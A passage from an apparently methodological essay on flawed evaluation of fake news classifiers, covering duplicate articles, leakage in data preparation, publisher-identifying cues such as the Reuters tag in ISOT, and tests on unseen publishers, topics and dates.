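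Comparing every pair of articles takes too long on large datasets. ISOT has about a billion pairs, and a collection of 6.7 million articles has about 22 trillion. MinHash speeds up each comparison by replacing an article's shingles with a short list of numbers. To get each number, the program uses a hash function to turn every shingle into an effectively random number and keeps the smallest.

Each distinct shingle in the two articles is equally likely to get the smallest number from a hash function. The articles' minimums match exactly when that shingle occurs in both, so the probability of a match equals their Jaccard similarity *s*. The share of matches across many hash functions estimates *s*. With 128 functions and a true similarity of 0.70, the standard error is about 0.04.

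Banding avoids most of the comparisons. The program divides each article's list into *b* bands of *r* numbers and sorts the articles by the contents of each band. It compares two articles only if they agree on every number in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability *s*^*r*, and none of the *b* bands agrees with probability (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*. The program therefore finds the pair with probability 1 − (1 − *s*^*r*)^*b*.

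| Similarity (*s*) | 20 bands of 5 numbers | 10 bands of 10 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | under 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | over 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Both settings use 100 hash functions. Longer bands produce fewer false candidates but miss a third of the pairs with a similarity of 0.8. Using 20 bands of 5 catches nearly all of those pairs, but also picks up many with a similarity of only about 0.5. A second step can then calculate the exact similarity of each candidate pair and discard those below a chosen threshold, but it can't recover pairs that the banding missed.

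The program can miss excerpts. If one site publishes the first half of another site's article, every shingle in the excerpt also occurs in the original, but the Jaccard similarity is only about 0.5. With 20 bands of 5, the program finds such a pair less than half the time, and a threshold of 0.7 would discard the pair even when it is found.

Measuring how much of one text appears in the other avoids this problem. *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025), a study of news about mpox, calculated the share of words in article A that also occur in article B, and linked the articles using a threshold of 95 percent. But it grouped articles only when the links ran in both directions, directly or through other articles, so an excerpt linked to its longer original in only one direction would not have counted as a copy.

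Shahriar and colleagues instead used a neural network to turn each article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treated pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.8 as duplicates. (Cosine similarity is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.) This can catch a rewritten story that shares few phrases with the original, but it may also match two independent reports on the same event.

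### Whether to delete the copies

No similarity threshold perfectly separates copies from independent articles, so the choice of threshold depends on what happens to the matches. If a researcher deletes them, each false match removes an independent article. The researcher can instead keep all the articles and put each group of similar ones entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. The threshold can then be looser, because a false match only keeps two unrelated articles together.

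Shahriar and colleagues did both. Many pink slime articles still followed templates after de-duplication, so they sorted these into clusters and assigned whole clusters to training or testing. They repeated this three times with different random choices. Their best model, a fine-tuned BERT, reached 89.3 percent accuracy at telling pink slime from local news. This is a fairer test than a random split, but we can't tell from the score how many points a random split would have added.

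Grouping similar articles can become impractical when the similarity threshold is loose. If article A resembles B and B resembles C, all three have to stay in the same set even if A and C have little in common. Such chains can join thousands of articles into one group that is too large to fit sensibly into either the training or test set. Grouping also doesn't fix the weighting problem from Weibo-16, so it makes sense to keep only one article per group in the test set.

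There is a case for leaving copies in. Mariano, Almada and colleagues argue in *FakenewsBR*, a Portuguese-language collection, that related stories recur across platforms in ways that reflect how misinformation spreads. A detector in use would meet many reposts of known fakes, and recognising them is useful. But a text search can do that without machine learning, and researchers usually present their classifiers as tools for judging new articles. Reporting accuracy separately for test articles with and without a copy in training would show how well a classifier handles both reposts and new articles.

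Mariano and colleagues used MinHash to find near-duplicates, with 128 hash functions, five-character shingles and a Jaccard threshold of 0.70. They flagged the matches for people to review instead of deleting them automatically, partly to find items with the same meaning but opposite labels. Automatically keeping the first copy of each would have made the choice of label arbitrary.

### Merged corpora

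Combining datasets can introduce more overlap, because the sources may contain the same articles. The record for the best-known merged corpus in this field, *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data*, lists four sources (Kaggle, McIntire, Reuters and BuzzFeed Political) and 72,134 articles, but no count of duplicates. The stated purpose of the merger was to prevent overfitting, which duplicates make worse.

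The sizes of the sources suggest that the compilers removed no articles when they combined them. ISOT has 44,898 articles, and Kishi and colleagues give 20,800 for the training file of the Kaggle dataset. The usual versions of the McIntire and BuzzFeed sets have 6,335 and 101 articles. These four numbers add up to exactly 72,134, the size of the combined dataset. *A novel approach to fake news classification using LSTM-based deep learning models* traces the Reuters part to a research group other than the one that made ISOT, but ISOT's article count fits the total.

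If that is right, ISOT makes up 62 percent of WELFake, and WELFake also contains ISOT's 6,063 surplus copies. In a random split with 80 percent in training, about 13 percent of WELFake's test articles would have an exact copy in the training set from ISOT alone. The 92.7 percent accuracy that Alzubaidi and Alawady reported on WELFake would then correspond to about 91.6 percent on test articles without such a copy, assuming that they removed no duplicates and that their model classified every copied article correctly. Any articles shared between the four sources would add to the overlap.

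A later project gives a rough upper limit for repeated headlines. Albtoush (2026), in *Arabic_Translated_LAIR_WELFAKE_dataset*, translated WELFake's headlines and LIAR's statements into Arabic and merged them. Cleaning reduced the merged set from 84,879 items to 74,559, or by 12 percent. The removed items included empty items, translation errors and texts with conflicting labels as well as duplicates. The cleaning also removed digits, Latin letters and common words, so some headlines that differed in English probably became identical.

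Merging datasets can itself create conflicting labels. Albtoush notes that WELFake codes fake as 0, while the new dataset codes it as 1. If someone merges two versions of a corpus that use opposite codes and forgets to reverse one set, an article that appears in both will be labeled fake in one copy and real in the other.

An exact duplicate check can also miss duplicates that come from different versions of one corpus. Some redistributed copies of ISOT keep the opening "WASHINGTON (Reuters)" and others lack it, so a corpus that draws on both kinds can contain the same article twice with slightly different text.

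FakenewsBR, which combines six earlier datasets, appears to contain duplicated items. Fake.br had 7,200 articles before the merger and 14,359 after it, while MuMiN-PT, a set of Twitter posts, grew from 1,404 to 2,806. Mariano and colleagues acknowledge discrepancies between their processing records and the final release but do not explain them. The near-exact doubling suggests that the merger may have included two versions of the same items. Checking for such pairs before splitting the corpus at random is important because Fake.br makes up 28 percent of it.

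### Errors in preparation

Researchers can also create copies themselves. Fake items are often much rarer than real ones, so researchers commonly oversample, repeating the rare items until the classes are the same size. This is harmless if they split the data first and oversample only the training set. If they oversample before the split, copies of the same item can land in both the training and test sets, which can do more damage than any other error in this section.

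Suppose a dataset has 1,000 fake and 9,000 real articles, and a researcher includes each fake article nine times. With 80 percent of the data in training, the chance that all eight other copies of a fake test article miss the training set is about 3 in a million. Almost every fake article in the test set therefore also appears in the training set. If the classifier has memorized them all and gets 70 percent of the real articles right, its accuracy is 85 percent. To reach 99 percent, it would still have to get 98 percent of the real articles right, and those have no copies in the training set.

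Augmentation carries the same risk. It creates altered versions of articles, for instance by replacing words with synonyms or translating a text into another language and back. All versions of an article belong on the same side of the split. *Fake News Dataset* (2021), a download that contains ISOT and three other corpora, describes its contents as "cleaned, augmented, and preprocessed" and already split 80:20. It does not state whether the augmentation came before or after the split. Anyone using the ready-made split would have to search it for altered copies to find out.

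In the REFORMS checklist, Kapoor and colleagues ask researchers to describe every change between the raw data and the model's input, preferably in a flow chart, which would let readers answer such questions quickly.

Calculating word statistics on all the data is a milder fault, and researchers often commit it by calculating TF-IDF weights before the split. Verma calculates them on the training articles only, so that the test articles don't influence the model's inputs. The rule is sound, but breaking it rarely changes much on a large corpus. For example, a word that occurs in 26 of ISOT's 27,177 training articles has a rarity factor of 7.91. If the word is about as common in the rest of the corpus, calculating the factor on all 38,826 articles gives 7.93.

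Selecting words by how well they predict the label is much riskier, because this step uses the test labels. With a few hundred articles and tens of thousands of words, some words will match the labels by luck across the whole dataset, including the test set. A model built on those words can score far above chance even when the labels are random. (Choosing between finished models by their test scores is a related error.)

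Shuffling the labels is a good way to catch such mistakes. Verma ran the complete procedure with randomly permuted labels and got a ROC-AUC of 0.497, about what guessing would give. A much higher value would have meant that the procedure was leaking information about the test labels.

Shuffling each article's label separately does not detect duplicates, because it gives copies of the same article unrelated labels. A researcher could instead assign one random label to all copies of an article. With an overlap of 19.4 percent and two equally common labels, a model that has memorized every copy would then be right about 60 percent of the time.

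## Wording and style that identify the publisher

Even after researchers delete the metadata columns and the duplicates, the text of an ISOT article still shows who published it. A model can predict the labels from the publisher's traces (*s* in Verma's notation) without using the content that bears on whether an article is true (*c*).

The table shows the four kinds of article that ISOT could contain and the label each would get.

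| | Article is true | Article is false |
|---|---|---|
| Published by Reuters | Real | Real |
| Published by a flagged website | Fake | Fake |

Classifying articles by truth and classifying them by publisher give different answers only for false Reuters articles and true articles from flagged websites. In both cases, the label agrees with the classification by publisher. If a flagged website correctly reports that the Senate has confirmed a judge, a model that classifies the report as true is marked wrong, and training adjusts the model to avoid that answer.

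Verma's argument that both rules fit the training data equally well therefore holds only if every Reuters article is true and every article from a flagged website is false. Each exception makes the publisher rule fit better than the other, so training on ISOT would favour it even if both were equally easy to learn.

This argument concerns which cues can improve a model's score on the data. It doesn't prove that a trained model ignores *c* completely, since false stories may also share subjects or claims that a model can learn. To find out which cues classifiers use, researchers remove possible cues and measure how the score changes.

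### The Reuters tag

The most obvious cue is the news agency's name. Reuters stories usually open with a dateline such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters) -". Verma found the tag "(Reuters)" in 99.21 percent of the real articles (all but about 170) and 0.04 percent of the fake ones (nine articles).

A one-line program that labels an article real if it contains the tag, and fake otherwise, would therefore be right about 99.6 percent of the time, with an F1 of 0.996. Verma's logistic regression model, which used the full text of the untreated corpus, scored slightly lower, at 0.9935.

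Verma then removed the opening dateline and every other mention of the agency from both classes and retrained the same kind of model. The table also shows the effect of removing exact duplicates.

| Version of ISOT (title and body) | F1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.9935 | |
| Agency name removed | 0.9886 | −0.49 |
| Duplicates removed | 0.9865 | −0.70 |
| Both removed | 0.9814 | −1.21 |

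The separate drops add up to 1.19 points, nearly the same as the combined drop, so the two faults seem to inflate the score independently. Fixing both almost triples the shortfall from a perfect score, from 0.0065 to 0.0186. But a paper reporting an F1 of 0.98 after this clean-up would still appear to have nearly solved fake news detection.

The model may have relied heavily on the tag even though removing it lowered the score by only half a point. The tag alone is enough for an F1 of 0.996, and the rest of the text is enough for 0.989. When two cues are each nearly sufficient, removing either one barely lowers the score, because the retrained model can use the other. The drop measures how hard a cue is to replace, which can be very different from how much the original model relied on it.

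### What remains after the clean-up

Verma ran several more experiments on the cleaned corpus to find out what kind of signal was left. In one, the model was trained on fewer articles. With 135 articles, its F1 was 0.680, not much better than the 0.631 it would get by calling everything fake. F1 rose to 0.870 with 271 articles and 0.933 with 543. The remaining 26,634 training articles added less than five points.

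Verma argues that tasks which require real inference don't usually level off after a few hundred examples. Quick learning is some evidence of a shortcut but doesn't prove there is one, since a classifier can also legitimately learn to tell sports reports from political ones with a few hundred examples. Learning this quickly does show that the two classes differ in some obvious way that recurs in most articles, and the truth of individual news reports is unlikely to be such a difference.

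Titles alone gave an F1 of 0.927, compared with 0.977 for bodies alone. A headline normally contains a claim but no evidence for it, so a model that scores this well on headlines is probably recognising their style or topic.

Changing how words were counted also made little difference. Verma tried nine versions, using single words, word pairs or triples, with different weightings and vocabularies of 5,000 to 175,406 terms. All scored between 0.977 and 0.984, and the smallest vocabulary scored highest.

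Verma also ranked the words by the size of the weight the model gave each, deleted the top-ranked words and measured the score again. Deleting a word also removed every word pair containing it.

| Strongest words deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.981 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 50 | 0.966 |
| 100 | 0.960 |
| 500 | 0.938 |
| 1,000 | 0.926 |

Without its 1,000 strongest words, the model still did about as well as it had on titles. Filtering out suspicious words can't remove the signal because it is spread across so much of the vocabulary. If "said" is gone, for example, the model can get much of the same information from "told" and "spokesman". Someone who cleans ISOT by hand will probably stop long before the thousandth word, leaving a corpus that looks clean but whose wording still identifies the publisher.

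The strongest words themselves mostly reflect publishing habits:

| Class | Words with a large weight | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Real | said, Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday, Friday, factbox | Reuters attributes statements to speakers, names the day of an event and publishes background summaries under the heading "Factbox" |
| Fake | video, watch, featured, image, Getty | The websites embed videos and print credits for featured images, often from the picture agency Getty Images |

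None of these words has much to do with whether a story is true. The program that collected the fake articles apparently saved the picture credits with the text, so a model can identify a web page by those credits.

The top twenty also include both "GOP" and "Republican", probably because Reuters prefers one name for the party and the websites prefer the other. "Minister" is also on the list, probably more because of subject than style. Nearly half of the real articles are world news, which often mentions foreign ministers, while the fake articles are mostly about American politics. Some of the remaining signal, which Verma calls a "register", must therefore come from differences in subject.

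### Grammar and word length

A classifier can tell most of ISOT's real and fake articles apart without seeing any particular word. *Sources Matter*, a master's thesis by Wang (2021; not the Wang who created LIAR), compared nine fake news datasets using four sets of features. On ISOT, a model given only counts of grammatical categories, such as nouns and past-tense verbs, was 88.4 percent accurate. One given counts of words for emotions, perception, reasoning and informal speech was 84.9 percent accurate. Labeling every article real would have been about 55 percent accurate. Both models used raw counts, so differences in article length probably contributed to their scores.

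Two of the other datasets are useful for comparison because their labels don't follow the publisher. For one, paid online workers rewrote 240 real news stories as fake ones, imitating a journalistic style. On this dataset, a classifier using grammar counts was 52.1 percent accurate and one using word counts was 63.5 percent accurate, where guessing would give 50. The other, FA-KES, contains reports on the Syrian war that its compilers checked individually against casualty records. A false report might differ from a true one only in the date, place or weapon. The classifier using word counts was 51.3 percent accurate on FA-KES, slightly worse than always answering "real".

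The same word-count method scored 98.9 percent on ISOT. The two smaller datasets have only 480 and 789 articles, so their scores are imprecise. The gap is more likely to come from the lack of publisher cues in their fake stories than from a shortage of training data. Verma's model needed just 543 ISOT articles to reach an F1 of 0.933.

Wang's thesis also reports that fake articles were easier to read than real ones in six of the nine datasets, but harder in ISOT. These differences probably reflect mostly article length rather than style. Readability formulas depend on words per sentence, and Wang removed non-text characters before applying them. If that included full stops, the software would have treated each article as one long sentence. The test statistics fit this explanation, because the values for grade level and word count are almost identical in most of the datasets.

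The Coleman–Liau index depends mainly on the number of letters per word, so this problem would not invalidate it. Judging by its statistic for ISOT, the Reuters articles score 0.64 standard deviations higher than the fake ones, which means they use noticeably longer words. On GossipCop, the celebrity part of FakeNewsNet, the difference is close to zero. Long words therefore seem to be a trait of the Reuters articles in ISOT rather than of true news in general.

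### Shuffled publisher labels

Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, tested how well a model can do if it learns only which publisher has which label. Using the 2018 release of NELA-GT, they randomly shuffled the labels among the publishers. A respected newspaper could now count as unreliable and a conspiracy site as reliable, but all articles from one publisher still shared a label. They then trained and tested on a random split, so articles from the same publishers were in both the training and test sets.

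| Model and input | True labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.5% | 66.3% |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2% | 74.4% |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 95.0% |

With shuffled labels, neither an article's truth nor its publisher's general reliability helps predict its label, and guessing would score 50 percent. A classifier can only score well by recognising the publisher and memorising its label. RoBERTa did this almost perfectly with full articles as input, which shows that the articles identify their publishers and that the network has enough capacity to memorise all the publishers' labels.

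Zhou and colleagues conclude that models trained on the true labels memorise publishers instead of doing the real task. The experiment makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because a model that can memorise publishers may not need to when the labels follow a pattern. With the true labels, it could learn that sensational wording goes with unreliable sites, a single rule that would cover many publishers. Shuffling the labels destroys this pattern and leaves memorising as the only option, so the two models could have reached 97 and 95 percent in different ways.

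The results on titles suggest that unreliable sites share some pattern. Both models lost about 11 points on titles when the labels were shuffled, compared with two points on full articles. A title carries fewer traces of its publisher, so memorising publishers is harder and any shared pattern matters more. That pattern may have nothing to do with truth and could be clickbait, political leaning or choice of subject.

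The 1.9-point gap on full articles doesn't measure how much RoBERTa learned about reliability, because memorising alone takes the score to 95 percent and leaves little room for anything else to raise it. A more direct test uses publishers that were not in the training data, and on those the model's accuracy fell to 80.4 percent.

### Celebrity names in FakeNewsNet

Zhou and colleagues found a different shortcut in FakeNewsNet, which should avoid the problem of publisher-level labels because it labels individual stories. When they trained a logistic regression model on its titles, the five strongest words for the unreliable class were "Trump", "Brad", "Pitt", "Jenner" and "Jennifer". For the reliable class they were "season", "at", "2018", "the" and "awards".

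Zhou and colleagues attribute this to selection bias, a distortion caused by which items end up in a dataset. Most of the unreliable stories have clickbait titles about celebrities because fact-checkers chose to examine those stories. The reliable sources have calmer titles on a wider range of subjects. A model trained on this data will tend to associate Brad Pitt's name with falsehood, even in a correct report about his next film.

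The word-count model was about 78 percent accurate on titles, and a BERT model given both the titles and the full articles was only 81 percent accurate. It isn't clear how much of either score comes from celebrity names. In the version of the dataset that Kishi and colleagues used, 75 percent of the articles are real. If the proportions were similar here, always answering "real" would score within a few points of both models.

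Some labels also don't fit the articles. FakeNewsNet used Google to find the original story behind each fact-check, and the search sometimes seems to have returned the wrong page. One article labelled unreliable reports celebrities' reactions to a terror attack in New York and includes their tweets.

Zhou and colleagues found an even plainer marker in r/Fakeddit, a dataset of about a million Reddit posts, each labeled by the forum it came from. One of the most predictive words was "psbattle", a prefix that one forum uses for its photo-editing contests. Like the Reuters tag, it identifies the source. A word-count model was right 86.9 percent of the time, slightly more often than the BERT models others had reported.

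### When house style is a fair signal

Some researchers would reply that a publisher's style is useful evidence. Careful newsrooms attribute their claims, and sites that rely on outrage write differently, so readers can reasonably distrust an article full of capital letters and exclamation marks. On this view, even the word "said" is a fair clue, because it shows that the reporter named a source.

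Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on the publisher labels of NELA-GT-2019 and tested it on ISOT, where it had an F1 of 0.961 without any training on that corpus. The model must have learned something that applies beyond a single dataset. However, NELA-GT may contain Reuters and some of the other websites in ISOT, in which case the model was partly recognising publishers it had seen in training. ISOT's labels also depend on the publisher, so the result is better evidence that the model recognises types of outlet than that it recognises false stories. The same model scored 0.600 on FakeNewsNet, although that dataset also differs in subject.

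Publisher-specific wording and style are most useful for questions about the outlet. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) compares articles from five propaganda sites that appeared after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine with articles from established newspapers. A fine-tuned RoBERTa told the two apart with 99.7 percent accuracy, and a TF-IDF model with 98.5 percent. Such a tool could help an investigator determine whether a new text belongs to this group of sites.

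A classifier that recognizes the publisher would be a poor guide to which articles are false. When people annotated a French sample from the same collection, they found false information in at most 30 percent of the propaganda articles. The sites mix slanted pieces with ordinary factual reports to look like real newspapers. Faye and colleagues say that their very high scores are suspicious and may not carry over to other data.

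A classifier that relies on house style also misjudges true stories from disreputable outlets. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a *Daily Mail* report that the politician Roy Moore was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million. The report was accurate and resembled same-day coverage by more highly rated outlets. NELA-GT labels it unreliable because a site that rates news outlets gave the *Daily Mail* a low score for factual reporting.

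Style can also separate groups of publishers while being a poor guide to whether a story is false. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues in which style features had an F1 of 0.78 at separating extremely partisan articles from mainstream ones, but only 0.46 at detecting fake news. It also cites an experiment by Wu, Guo and Hooi, who had a language model rewrite fake stories in the style of reputable outlets. The F1 of leading detectors fell by as much as 38 percent. Style is therefore a weak defence against people who want to deceive, because they can change it with a rewriting program.

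A classifier that relies on style can also mislabel articles from honest publishers whose style is unusual. Lai asked four large language models whether real articles from GossipCop were real or fake, without first training them on the dataset. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of wrongly flagging articles was 10.1 percentage points higher for entertainment stories than for political or crime reporting, and GPT-5.2's was 8.8 points higher. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference.

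In Lai's next experiment, rewriting the entertainment stories in the style of hard news, with their main claims unchanged, had only small and inconsistent effects. The breathless style of celebrity news therefore seems to explain little of the problem. In a sample of the errors, the models often treated claims about private lives as impossible to verify, or entertainment journalism as less trustworthy in general. So a model can be biased against a kind of publication even when the wording no longer identifies it. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as a fact-checker of entertainment news roughly halved its false alarms, but a similar instruction did little for GPT-5.2.

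### Features less tied to individual publishers

If particular words reveal the publisher, one remedy is to give the classifier more general features. Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, tried this with about 21,000 articles from the 2020 and 2021 releases of NELA-GT. They limited the number of articles per publisher so that no outlet would dominate, trained the models on publisher labels, and tested them on articles shared on Facebook that fact-checkers had rated individually.

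Their style features include punctuation, word length, parts of speech and emotional tone. They added four counts from the web page: advertisements, links to other sites, links to Facebook and links to Twitter. They reasoned that many fake news sites exist to earn advertising money and depend on readers to share their stories.

| Features | Accuracy on NELA-GT | Accuracy on fact-checked articles |
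|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF word counts, neural network | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA (a small language model) | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Style only, gradient boosting | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Style, adverts and links, gradient boosting | 0.94 | 0.75 |

Word features scored higher than the other features on NELA-GT, but the others did as well or better on the fact-checked articles. A different set of style features reached 0.73 without adverts or links. The style models' errors were also more evenly balanced between fake and true articles than LLaMA's. LLaMA identified 95 percent of the fake articles but only 47 percent of the true ones, while the best model in the table identified 77 percent of the fake articles and 72 percent of the true ones.

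A version with 33 selected features scored 0.76. Hoy and Koulouri chose those features partly by how much they helped on the Facebook articles, so this figure is probably a little too high.

The comparison may also be unfair to the word-based models. Hoy and Koulouri deliberately kept all the text on each web page instead of isolating the article. The input would therefore have included menus, footers and copyright notices, which often contain the publisher's name. A word-based model trained on cleaner text might have relied less on such cues and done better on new sites.

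A classifier that counts adverts is still using information about the publisher. The number of adverts usually depends on a site's page design, so it is likely to be similar for true and false stories on the same site. The count helps because it identifies a type of business, and new sites of that type will have similar counts. It is therefore more general than memorised publisher names, but a classifier that relies on it will still penalise an honest local paper that carries too many adverts.

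Faye and colleagues take a related approach to propaganda. They represent each article with 300 numbers that summarise its vocabulary and 35 more for its genre, topic and persuasion techniques, such as loaded language or exaggeration. They report that their model outperformed comparable models that used only the text, including on data splits meant to test how well it handles new sources.

Some of the added features are also closely tied to the two groups of publishers. An automatic classifier labeled more than 90 percent of the propaganda articles as opinion or satire, while the share of straight reporting was more than six times as high in the newspapers. A model could do well on this data by flagging opinion pieces, but it would then misclassify the opinion pages of ordinary newspapers.

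Better features can't make up for information missing from the labels. Verma suggests building datasets that include both true and false articles from the same publisher, for instance by collecting stories that an outlet later retracted or corrected. Recognising the outlet would then not help a classifier, because it would predict both labels equally well. It would be hard to build a large dataset this way, since outlets retract few stories and many corrections concern a single name or number in an otherwise accurate article.

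## Test sets with unseen publishers, topics or dates

Few datasets contain both true and false articles from the same publisher, but researchers can split existing data differently. A random split puts every large publisher, topic and period in both the training and test sets, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. *Truth over Tricks* (2025), a study of shortcuts in misinformation detection, treats random splitting as the standard setting and notes that it gives the training, validation and test sets similar distributions. A stricter test uses publishers, topics or dates that are absent from the training data.

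### How to build the splits

For a source-disjoint split, a researcher randomly assigns each publisher, with all its articles, to training, validation or testing. For a topic-disjoint split, the researcher does the same with subjects or news events. For a chronological split, the researcher sorts the articles by date and typically trains on the oldest 70 percent, validates on the next 10 percent and tests on the newest 20 percent.

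| Split | What the training data lacks | What can still be on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Source-disjoint | The test publishers' style, stock phrases and page layout | The same events, and stories that several sites copied |
| Topic-disjoint | The names and vocabulary of the test topics | The same publishers |
| Chronological | Later events and the names that came with them | The same publishers and long-running topics |

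Publishers differ greatly in size, so moving one large site from the training set to the test set can change the share of fakes in both. To reduce this problem, Wang, Vu and Singhal (2026), in *The Tag is the Signal*, generate 2,048 candidate splits, keep the most balanced one and repeat the procedure 50 times. Their data are messages from the app Telegram, each labelled by the reputation of the website it links to. Splitting by website can leave messages from the same Telegram channel in both sets, so they also run a separate test that splits by channel.

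If one publisher runs several websites with the same content, a split by web address could put one site in the training set and another in the test set. Grouping sites by owner, or by how much text they share, would prevent this.

### Results on unseen publishers

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues split the publishers in NELA-GT-2018 at random five times. They kept the two classes equal in size, so guessing would score 50 percent.

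| Model and input | Random split | Unseen publishers (mean) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, title | 77.5% | 67.2% | 4.1 |
| RoBERTa, title | 85.2% | 70.4% | 4.3 |
| RoBERTa, title and article | 96.9% | 80.4% | 11.9 |

RoBERTa's score fell the most with full articles as input, which fits the earlier finding that it could memorise almost every publisher's label from them. But its average score was still the highest. Full articles still helped it on unseen sites, so it had learned something that several publishers share.

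RoBERTa scored above 90 percent on one set of test publishers and below 60 percent on another, while its scores on random splits were stable. A paper that tried only one source-disjoint split could have reported either result. Even the mean across such splits, 80.4 percent, has a standard error of about 5 points.

Zhou and colleagues suspected that RoBERTa does well on sites that resemble those in training. For each test site, they divided the distance to the nearest training site with the opposite label by the distance to the nearest one with the same label. The ratio averaged 11.6 for the ten sites RoBERTa classified best and 5.8 for the ten it classified worst. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured the distances in RoBERTa's internal representation of the articles. RoBERTa bases its predictions on that representation, so sites it classifies correctly will tend to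 be near training sites with the same label.

The model's errors were also concentrated in political news, while it did well on sports. This is a problem because people have more reason to fake political stories.

An earlier study, Bozarth and Budak's *Toward a Better Performance Evaluation Framework for Fake News Classification* (2020), found a similar drop with five other published classifiers. They trained each one on articles from 90 percent of the websites and tested it on articles from the remaining 10 percent, using ten random splits of the sites. Before training, they deleted about 4,100 words and phrases that name news sites.

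One system, a neural network that uses counts of words and word pairs, had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on a random split of NELA-GT and 0.72 on unseen sites. This means that when it ranked pairs of one fake and one real article, it put 3 percent in the wrong order on the random split and 28 percent on the unseen sites. Deleting the publishers' names had left their writing habits in the text. For example, Bozarth and Budak note that the *New York Times* puts "Mr." before the president's name.

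A system that used only style and psychological word categories dropped less, from 0.80 to 0.73. That result comes from a different dataset, of articles about the 2016 election, so the features may not be the only reason for the smaller drop. General features don't always prevent a large drop. Bozarth and Budak excluded another system, which used the HTML code of web pages, after its AUC fell from 0.92 on its training sites to 0.69 on new ones. Hoy and Koulouri's counts of adverts and links could have a similar weakness.

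On unseen sites, four of the five systems wrongly flagged conservative mainstream sites significantly more often than liberal ones, even after a correction for multiple comparisons. Four of the five also wrongly flagged small credible sites more often than large ones. The score therefore depends on which real publishers are in the test set as well as which fake ones.

Recent studies use such splits more often, though not all of them give clear results. Wang and colleagues tested classifiers on 65,933 Telegram messages that linked to unseen websites. A TF-IDF model reached a macro F1 of 0.761, and their own method reached 0.821. Their method uses a language model to tag each message's theme, type of claim, call to action and evidence, then predicts the label from those tags. Telegram messages are short, so the scores aren't directly comparable with those on news articles, but they are close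 to what Zhou and colleagues found and well below 99 percent.

Faye and colleagues also tested their propaganda classifiers on unseen sources, but those results are weak evidence. Their small text-only model had an accuracy of 79.45 percent and an F1 of 0.885 on a random split, and 20.54 percent and 0 on new sources. A program that gives every article the same label could get nearly the same scores. If 79.45 percent of the test articles are propaganda, labeling them all propaganda gives an accuracy of 79.45 percent and an F1 of 2 × 0.7945 / (1 + 0.7945), or 0.885. Labeling them all ordinary news gives an accuracy of about 20.5 percent and an F1 of 0.

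So the model apparently gave every article within a test the same answer, and that answer changed between the two tests. It had learned nothing useful even on the random split. The fuller model, with added features for genre, topic and persuasion, was 79.45 percent accurate on new sources, the same as always answering "propaganda".

### Unseen topics in ISOT

ISOT has only one publisher of real articles and doesn't name the fake ones, so a proper source-disjoint split is impossible. Verma split it by subject instead:

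| | Training and validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Real | politicsNews | worldnews |
| Fake | News, politics, left-news | Government News, US_News, Middle-east |

This gave 24,326 training, 3,476 validation and 11,024 test articles. About 1,310 of the test articles, or 11.9 percent, were fake. The original files contain 3,131 fake articles under those three subjects, so removing duplicates eliminated more than half of them. Without that step, articles filed under several subjects could have been in both the training and test data despite the split.

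The table compares the results with those from a random split and a chronological split. "Best F1" is the highest F1 any cut-off could achieve on the test set.

| Test | Model | Share fake | F1 | Best F1 | Average precision | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Linear | 46.1% | 0.9905 | 0.9918 | 0.9995 | 0.9995 |
| Random | DistilBERT | 46.1% | 0.9993 | 0.9997 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| Unseen topics | Linear | 11.9% | 0.8067 | 0.8887 | 0.9475 | 0.9872 |
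| Unseen topics | DistilBERT | 11.9% | 0.2592 | 0.8023 | 0.8711 | 0.9654 |
| Later dates | Linear | 11.3% | 0.9774 | 0.9809 | 0.9964 | 0.9993 |
| Later dates | DistilBERT | 11.3% | 0.9922 | 0.9946 | 0.9999 | 1.0000 |

On unseen topics, the linear model still caught 95 percent of the fake articles, down from 99 percent. Its false-positive rate (the share of real articles it flagged as fake) changed more, rising from 0.6 to 5.5 percent.

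Reuters wrote the real articles in both the training and the test set. A model that had learned only Reuters' house style should still have recognised it in world news. The extra false alarms suggest that the model relied partly on the vocabulary of American political coverage, and was more likely to label articles without it as fake.

### The effect of the class mix

The linear model's F1 fell by 18.4 points, but the test set also contained a much smaller share of fakes, which lowers precision by itself. If π is the share of fakes, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

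precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*).

With *r* = 0.95, *f* = 0.055 and π = 0.119, the fakes the model catches make up 11.3 percent of all articles and the false alarms 4.8 percent. Precision is 0.113/(0.113 + 0.048), or 0.70. If the model's error rates stay the same but π is 0.461, precision is 0.438/(0.438 + 0.030), or 0.94.

Verma corrected for this with prior-matched scoring, which keeps all the fake test articles and randomly draws just enough real ones (about 1,530) to bring the share of fakes back to 46.1 percent. The linear model's F1 averaged 0.943 over 20 draws. Verma concludes that most of the 18.4-point drop came from the class mix and a badly placed cut-off.

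That conclusion depends on which class mix serves as the standard. The same formula shows what the model would have scored with its original error rates if only 11.9 percent of articles had been fake:

| Share fake | F1 with error rates from the random split | F1 with error rates on unseen topics |
|---|---|---|
| 46.1% | 0.991 | 0.943 |
| 11.9% | 0.973 | 0.807 |

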